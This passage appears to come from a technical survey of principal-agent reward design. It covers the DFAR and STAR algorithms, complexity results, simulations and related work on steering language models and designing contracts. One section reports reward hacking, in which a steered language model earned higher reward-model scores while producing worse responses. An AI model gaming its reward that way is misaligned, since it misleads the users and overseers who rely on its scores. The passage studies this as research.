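| Default | 0.59 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With a budget of 0.1, the principal can induce the second action and get 0.8. DFAR runs with the larger budget of 0.2. Under the rounded rewards, inducing the third action takes exactly 0.2, so DFAR chooses it and promises the agent that amount. Under the true rewards, inducing it takes 0.29. The agent would get 0.50 from the third action and 0.59 from its default, so it keeps to the default, and the principal gets nothing instead of the guaranteed 0.7. In general, inducing the path that DFAR chooses can take almost $B+2H\varepsilon$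 under the true rewards.

Rounding only the principal's rewards avoids the problem. For each state and each rounded total the principal could get from there, an algorithm can record the largest exact total the agent could get with it. At s0 it picks the principal's highest total for which the agent's loss is at most $B$. The promises then stay within the original budget, and the principal loses at most $H\varepsilon$.

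This is an established idea for shortest paths. Ashvinkumar (2026), in *A Deterministic Near-Linear Time Approximation Algorithm for Restricted Shortest Paths*, describes two earlier algorithms. One respects the cap and finds a path at most $1+\varepsilon$ times as long as the best. The other finds a path no longer than the best but may exceed the cap by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. Both take time roughly proportional to the number of edges times the number of vertices. Ashvinkumar's own algorithm allows both errors, and its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of edges, but also with $1/\varepsilon^9$, which is a billion at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

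Recording exact prices also shows that STAR's approach can work on a DDP. Parent states conflict when random transitions can take the agent to the same state by several routes under one policy. On a deterministic path, the agent enters each state from only one parent, so a table of the best utility for each state and remaining budget gives consistent promises.

### Cycles and unequal costs

To handle cycles, Ben-Porat and colleagues make $H$ copies of every state, one for each time step, and let each action lead from one layer of copies to the next. The agent can't return to an earlier layer, so the new process has no cycles. It has $H$ times as many states, which raises the running time to $O(|S||A|H^2/\varepsilon\cdot\log(|A|H/\varepsilon))$.

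The copies can also increase the budget the principal needs. Suppose an agent makes the same choice three times in one state. Each time, the default gives the agent 0.5, while the alternative gives the agent 0.3 and the principal 1. In P1, a single promise of 0.2 on the alternative is enough to change all three choices, because the agent can collect it each time. The principal then gets 3. In the layered process, the three visits are separate states, so changing all three choices takes promises totaling 0.6. With a budget of 0.2, DFAR can change only one, and the principal gets 1. Its guarantee for a DDP with cycles therefore applies to a principal who makes a separate promise for each time step.

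If promises cost more at some state-action pairs than at others, DFAR can store triples instead of pairs, with the total cost as the third number, but it can then miss cheaper placements, much as STAR does. For example, if promises on the step from s0 to s2 cost double, the even split on the path to s5 costs 0.6, while placing the full 0.4 on the last step induces the same path for 0.4.

### The simulation

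Ben-Porat and colleagues compared DFAR with brute force on 10,000 random DDPs. Each has an initial state followed by five layers of ten states, and each state has ten actions, each leading to a different state in the next layer. They drew all agent and principal rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each DDP has 100,000 paths, few enough to check exhaustively. The experiment took about 15 hours on a standard PC.

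One comparison fixed the budget at 1 and varied $\varepsilon$. DFAR's average utility always lay between the lower bound from Corollary 1 and the optimum. Another varied the budget from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. At zero budget the principal gets 2.5 on average, because the agent ignores her rewards and takes five steps, each worth 0.5 to her on average. As the budget grows, smaller values of $\varepsilon$ bring DFAR closer to the optimum, and larger budgets reduce the effect of rounding.

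The lower bound is weak when the grid is coarse. With five steps and $\varepsilon=0.2$, $H\varepsilon$ is 1, which is the entire budget in the first comparison. Corollary 1 then guarantees only the zero-budget optimum minus 1, or about 1.5 on average, which is less than the 2.5 the principal would get by doing nothing. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the reductions in budget and utility are only 0.05 each.

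Part of the reported shortfall may come from how the simulation counts utility. Ben-Porat and colleagues attribute the bumps in DFAR's curve to a limit on the principal's reward for an action, which can't exceed the largest multiple of $\varepsilon$ below 1. That limit applies to the rounded reward, but the principal receives the full reward when the agent takes the action.

The instances are also too small to show DFAR's speed advantage. By the formula in Theorem 5, DFAR with $\varepsilon=0.01$ needs about three million operations on each, while brute force checks 100,000 paths. With 20 layers, brute force would have to check $10^{20}$ paths, while DFAR would need about 57 million operations.

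The experiment did not test STAR or use real data, and it covered only cases where the principal's and agent's rewards were independent. Independent rewards favour the principal, since an action that is slightly worse for the agent is often much better for her. If their interests were opposed, with $R^P=1-R^A$, her gain on any path would equal the agent's loss, and a budget of $B$ could raise her utility by at most $B$. In the six-road example, by contrast, a budget of 0.2 raises her utility by 0.4.

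### When routes merge and chance remains

A real drive across town has both merging routes and random delays, so neither guarantee covers it. The formula for the smallest sufficient promise can also fail there. Suppose chance sends the agent to one of two states. In each, its default action gives it 0.2 and ends the process, while the other action gives it nothing and leads to a shared state, where its only action gives the principal 1. The principal could change the agent's behaviour by promising 0.2 at each of the two states, but a single promise of 0.2 at the shared state has the same effect for half the total. The smallest promise needed to change one choice can therefore depend on which other choices the principal wants to change, and STAR cannot account for this.

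Exact methods still work on such processes, but they aren't guaranteed to be fast. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, use a mixed-integer linear program for general MDPs with a cap on total bonuses. In their main application, a network's defender places decoys to lure an attacker away from real targets. They also look for bonuses that still work if the attacker breaks ties unfavourably or the defender has slightly misjudged the attacker's rewards. Such bonuses can achieve the defender's best payoff whenever that payoff doesn't require the whole budget. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the setting to a leader who offers payments to several followers, each with its own MDP, and treats the leader's choice as a bilevel problem.

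Results on related problems show how much the difficulty depends on the exact model. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, study a designer who may raise or lower an agent's rewards so that it avoids certain forbidden actions. The designer has no budget but wants to change the rewards as little as possible, as measured by the square root of the sum of squared changes. They prove that even a rough approximation is NP-hard. For any constant $p$ between 0 and 1, no fast algorithm can always come within a factor of

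$$\sqrt{(|S||A|)^{1-p}}$$

of the smallest change, unless P = NP (that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). With 10,000 state-action pairs and $p$ close to 0, this factor is nearly 100.

The theorem doesn't extend to P1, where the principal maximises her utility under a cap. Banihashem and colleagues can solve their problem efficiently when actions don't affect the next state, because the designer can then treat each state separately. P1 remains NP-hard in that case because even if both actions in each state of the knapsack lottery led to the same end state, the principal would still have to choose which states to pay for.

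Hidden effort is another source of difficulty. Feldman and colleagues show that, in their model of several workers and a firm budget, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best value unless P = NP. This holds even for identical workers when the numbers of workers, effort levels and possible outcomes are all unlimited. If any one of these numbers is fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction. With $n$ workers, such an algorithm can always guarantee $1/n$ of the best value, which is the optimum when there is only one worker. P1 is NP-hard even though it has a single agent whose actions the principal can reward directly, so its difficulty has a different origin.

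According to *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (2020), a principal who knows the agent's motivation can find the best sequence of incentives for a desired behaviour in polynomial time. If she doesn't know it, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

The results for DDPs rely on an agent that plans consistently. *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (2016) considers an agent that gives too much weight to immediate costs and may abandon its plan halfway through a task. The principal places rewards along the way and wants to limit what the agent collects. Deciding whether she can motivate it without paying anything is NP-complete. Since any multiple of zero is zero, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest budget within any ratio unless P = NP.

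These theorems don't establish how well a fast algorithm could approximate P1 when different paths can lead to the same state and transitions are random. Ben-Porat and colleagues leave such processes to future work.

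## What the model says about reward design and AI alignment

In ordinary reward design, the designer writes the whole reward and the agent has no aims apart from it. In P1, the agent already has its own aims, and the principal can only add bonuses. These change what the agent does but leave $R^A$ as it was. In the six-road example, a driver who goes to s3 for a bonus of 0.2 will return to s4 as soon as the company withdraws the offer. Training, by contrast, changes the AI system itself, so the new behaviour can persist after the rewards stop. The principal in P1 is more like someone who wants to influence an AI system that she can't retrain, perhaps because another company runs it.

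Bonuses also steer the agent by whatever reward the principal has specified, even if that reward is wrong. Suppose the navigation company credits the step from s2 to s5 with 0.6 because the road passes an advertiser's shop, but the shop has closed and the step is worth nothing. With a budget of 0.2, the company induces the agent to take the path to s3 and gets 0.6. With a budget of 0.4, it induces the path to s5, which it values at 1.0 but which brings only 0.4, so the larger budget leaves it worse off. Neither STAR nor DFAR would reveal the mistake, since both take $R^P$ as given.

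### A language model as the agent

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, study a similar game in which the agent is a language model. They list the 2024 paper among the three closest lines of earlier work, and say that their agent responds differently. The principal has a reward model $r_U$, which scores each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by how much the user should like it. She passes a reward $r$ to the language model, and $r$ need not equal $r_U$. The language model then chooses the distribution $\rho$ over responses that maximises

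$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_{\text{base}}).$$

The second term penalizes departures from the base policy $\rho_{\text{base}}$, the model's behaviour before any steering. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the steered policy is from the base policy, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Developers use this penalty to keep the text fluent. The solution multiplies each base probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

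This fits the principal-agent picture better than it first appears to. Expanding the KL term turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}\big[r(x,y)+\beta\log\rho_{\text{base}}(y|x)\big]+\beta H(\rho),$$

where the entropy $H(\rho)$ is larger when the probability is more spread out. The language model behaves as if it already had a reward of $\beta\log\rho_{\text{base}}$ for each response, and $r$ is a bonus on top.

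In Wang and colleagues' example, $\beta$ is 1 and a political prompt has two possible responses. The base model gives a left-leaning response with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2.

| Rewards passed on (left-leaning, neutral) | Probability of neutral response | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 1.10 |
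| 1, 2 (the user's true values) | 0.23 | 1.23 |
| 0, 3 (shaped) | 0.69 | 1.69 |

The base probabilities favour the left-leaning response by log 9, or about 2.2. The user's true values differ by only 1, too little to outweigh that, but the shaped rewards differ by 3, which is enough. Exaggerating the user's preference therefore serves the user better than reporting it accurately.

With only two responses, tripling the true values would have the same effect as the shaped rewards, because only the difference matters. With more responses, the principal also has to decide how to place the ones in between. Wang and colleagues solve this for rewards that must lie between 0 and a cap $B$. Their theorem states that the best reward gives $B$ to every response the user values above a threshold $m^*$ and 0 to every response below it. The threshold equals the average utility that this reward produces:

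$$m^*(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho_{r^*}}[r_U(x,y)].$$

Raising the reward for one response makes it more likely and all the others less likely. This helps the user if the response is better than the current average and hurts if it is worse, so the best reward for any response is either the highest or the lowest allowed, except when the response's value equals the average.

In a new example, the user values three responses at 0, 1 and 2. Their base probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 respectively, $\beta$ is 1 and the cap is 3.

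| Rewards passed on | User's utility |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (true values) | 0.32 |
| 0, 0, 3 (only the favourite) | 0.41 |
| 0, 1.5, 3 (true values scaled up to the cap) | 0.54 |
| 0, 3, 3 (threshold) | 0.76 |

Rewarding only the favourite does badly because the base model almost never produces it. The threshold rule also gives the full reward to the second response, because its value of 1 exceeds the resulting average of 0.76.

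### Why this version is easy to solve

The cap in this problem applies to each reward separately. Rewarding one response in full doesn't reduce what is available for the others, so the principal avoids the trade-offs of the knapsack problem and only has to find a cut-off. With 20 responses, there are about 20 cut-offs to compare. Wang and colleagues find the cut-off by bisection, using a sample of responses from the base model.

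The language model's behavior also changes smoothly with the reward, without the jumps in P1. A slightly larger reward for a response makes that response slightly more likely, so the principal can calculate the effect of a small change and improve her reward step by step.

Wang and colleagues tested a version of the rule with a gradual rise instead of a sharp cut-off on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct. They used it to steer the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word) without changing the models' weights, so the base policy returns when the steering stops, just as the default policy returns in P1. Their method got the highest average reward in every setting, though some gains were small, such as 3.33 against 3.23 for the same steering method with unshaped rewards.

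They also had GPT-4 compare responses to 300 prompts in each setting. It rated the shaped method's response as better or equal in 66.83% of comparisons with unshaped rewards, and in 69.6% and 66.65% of comparisons with two simpler ways of rescaling rewards. These figures include ties, so two equally good methods would score above 50%, or about 67% if a third of the comparisons were ties.

The same experiments show the risk of a principal weighting an imperfect reward heavily. When Wang and colleagues increased the weight on uncapped rewards, the reward model's scores rose, but GPT-4 rated the responses worse than the unsteered model's in more than 60% of comparisons. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by producing worse results. A tight cap prevented it. Wang and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence is at most $TB/\beta$ for a response of $T$ tokens, so a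 lower cap tightens the limit. But the limit is loose for long responses. With 100 tokens, $B=10$ and $\beta=1$, it is 1,000, while raising a response's probability from 0.1 to 1 requires a divergence of only 2.3.

A cap limits the damage from a wrong reward but doesn't correct the reward. Wang and colleagues note that if the reward model reflects malicious or misaligned preferences, the steered model may become misaligned too.

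### When the principal does not know the agent's reward

Their principal knows the base policy, or can at least sample from it. The principal in P1 needs to know $R^A$, because every price in STAR and DFAR depends on it. Zhang and Parkes's 2008 method, active indirect elicitation, doesn't require that knowledge. The principal makes an offer, observes what the agent does, and discards every reward function that would have led to different behaviour. She then uses the remaining reward functions to design the next offer. In their experiments, she usually found the best incentives within a few rounds.

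Suppose the company in the six-road example knows only that the driver would lose between 0 and 0.5 by going to s3 instead of s4. It offers 0.25, and the driver switches. It then offers 0.125 and 0.1875, which the driver refuses, and 0.21875, which the driver accepts. After four offers, the company knows that the true loss, 0.2, is between 0.1875 and 0.21875. This works only if the driver judges each offer separately. A driver who foresaw the later offers could refuse the early ones to get a higher offer.

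*On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* treats a harder version, in which the principal has to learn about the agent and persuade it during a single interaction. She knows the agent is one of several types, each with its own reward function. Whatever the type, she must bring the agent to a target state with the highest possible probability, at the lowest worst-case expected cost. She has no budget cap, and the agent considers only its immediate reward. The PSPACE-hardness mentioned earlier applies when her offers can depend on everything that has happened. If she has to fix her offers for each state in advance, the problem becomes NP-complete, which is still hard but probably less so.

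The exception is when one type always demands at least as much as any other. The principal can then make every offer large enough for that type, and a linear program finds the cheapest way to do so. For a navigation company, that type might be a driver in a hurry, provided that such a driver wants more than everyone else for every detour.

### Indifferent and imperfect agents

STAR and DFAR rely on the agent to break ties in the principal's favour. Ben-Porat and colleagues also consider an approximate agent, which even accepts a small loss to benefit the principal. An agent that makes ordinary mistakes has no tendency to favour the principal, so extending the model to approximate agents doesn't protect her against those mistakes.

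Wu and colleagues use spare budget to keep the desired policy optimal even if every bonus changes a little. They call such a set of bonuses an *interior-point allocation*. In the six-road example, getting the agent to s3 takes a bonus of 0.2. If the principal has a budget of 0.3 and offers all of it for the step from s1 to s3, the path to s3 is worth 1.0 to the agent and the default is worth 0.9. The principal still gets her 0.6 if the agent values the bonus at 0.21 instead of 0.3.

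They also study an agent that chooses worse actions with a probability that falls as the loss grows. The agent maximises its reward plus an entropy term, much like the language model above, and a parameter $\tau$ sets how noisy its choices are. In their main setting, where the principal gains whenever the agent visits certain states, her payoff under an interior-point allocation is at least

$$\Big(1-\frac{2\tau\log|A|}{b(1-\gamma)}\Big)$$

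times what a perfectly rational agent would give her. Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $b$ is the agent's loss from taking its second-best policy instead of its best. With four actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\tau=0.01$ and $b=1$, she keeps at least 72%. If $b$ is 0.2, the expression is negative and guarantees nothing. A principal who expects mistakes should therefore try to make the desired policy clearly better for the agent.

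### Paying for results

P1 also assumes that the principal sees each action and can reward it directly, but often she sees only the result. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) study contracts for this situation in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, with AI agents run by different parties in mind. A contract is a set of payments that depend on outcomes. The principal subtracts these from her own utility, and their total is not capped.

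One of their examples shows what hidden actions cost her. In each state, the agent can make an effort, which costs it 0.8 and produces a good outcome with probability 0.9. It can also do nothing, which is free and produces a good outcome with probability 0.1. A good outcome is worth 14/9 to the principal. Taking a single state alone, a payment of $b$ for a good outcome makes effort worthwhile if

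$$0.9b-0.8\ \ge\ 0.1b,$$

so $b$ must be at least 1. She then pays 0.9 on average and keeps 0.5. If she could see the effort, she would pay 0.8 for it and keep 0.6. Without a contract, she gets about 0.16.

For longer problems, Ivanov and colleagues alternate between finding the agent's best response to the contracts and finding the principal's best contracts given that response. Each round settles one more step, starting from the end, so a problem with $T$ steps takes at most $T+1$ rounds. Each resulting contract is the best one for the principal from that state onward, so she can't gain by threatening to withhold a payment that she would want to make when the time came.

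*Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) lets the principal commit to such threats. On the six roads, where two routes lead to s4, she could promise to pay for a later result only if the agent had reached s4 through s2. Payments that depend on history can earn her more, and good contracts of this kind are also easier to compute. Finding the best contracts that depend only on the current state and time step is NP-hard, even approximately, but Bollini and colleagues compute near-optimal history-dependent ones in polynomial time. Their method tracks a single number, the future utility that the principal has promised the agent, instead of the whole history.

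This doesn't avoid the hardness of P1. In the knapsack lottery, the agent makes only one choice, so the principal gains nothing from using history and still has to divide a fixed total among the states.

Ivanov and colleagues also tried contracts on learning agents in the Coin Game, a standard test of cooperation. Two agents collect coins on a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps, and each gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other's. Their combined reward is highest if each leaves the other's coins alone, but selfish agents take them. The principal wanted to maximise the combined reward with the smallest possible payments. During training, the agents did as well as fully cooperative ones, with payments of just over 30% of their combined reward. New agents, trained from scratch under the finished contracts, did similarly well and followed the principal's recommendations in about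 80% to 90% of states. Paying out the same share as a flat proportion of the combined reward worked much less well. The experiment didn't include hidden actions, because the payments depended on the agents' actual moves.

### Experiments from 2026

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* by Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), the principal can't calculate how the agents will respond to rewards, so she learns by trial and error. One language model, the solver, writes a program or abstains. Another, the auditor, writes a test to expose a bug or lets the program pass. Heavier penalties for bad programs deter the solver, but they also give the auditor fewer bugs to find and less incentive to look. Since no fixed reward keeps both models' behavior stable, a controller repeatedly chooses among eight sets of rewards, trains both models and measures the outcome. Unlike the bonuses in P1,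 these rewards change the agents' weights.

Agarwal and colleagues ran 80 rounds with a seven-billion-parameter coding model. The share of the solver's outputs that were wrong programs fell from 0.619 to 0.286. That share ended at 0.608 and 0.598 in two runs with fixed rewards, and at 0.622 when they trained the solver alone. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

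The results were less clear on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming tasks. The solver trained with changing rewards gave wrong programs on 56.75% of tasks, against 84% for one of the fixed rewards. But it also abstained much more often and solved fewer tasks overall, and it scored lower than the untrained model on the principal's own measure. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a different mix of easy and hard tasks. The measure may also have contributed. They intended abstaining to be better than giving a wrong answer, but they valued abstaining at 0.1 and a wrong answer that the auditor catches at 0.5. Under those values, a wrong answer is worth more on average than abstaining whenever the auditor catches at least three-quarters of the errors.

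*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* returns to agents with fixed rewards. The principal's reward now depends on what several agents do together, and she subtracts the cost of her payments from it. The algorithm adjusts the payments and policies in small steps and provably converges to a stationary point, where no small change brings an improvement. This point may be far from the best solution.

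In a small example from the paper, the first agent changes its behaviour for a payment of 1 and the second for a payment of 2. The principal gets 5 if only one of them changes and 6 if both do.

| Payments to the two agents | Principal's net utility |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 4 |
| 0, 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 3 |

All four are stationary points. From (0, 0), a small payment costs money and changes nothing, so an algorithm that takes small steps stays there and never reaches the available value of 4.

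The main experiment has the same difficulty. Two robots move around a 6 × 6 grid that has a main goal worth 10 to them and two lesser goals worth 8. The principal wants both robots at the lesser goals. All three runs began with payments of 2 to each robot, but the robots' starting policies differed. When the robots began with their own best responses, the payments fell to 1.62 and 1.82 and the principal's objective ended at 0.07. When only one robot began with a high chance of reaching the lesser goals, the objective ended at 1.75. When both began with the policies that were best for the principal, the payments rose to 3.23 and 4.36 and the objective ended at 8.94.
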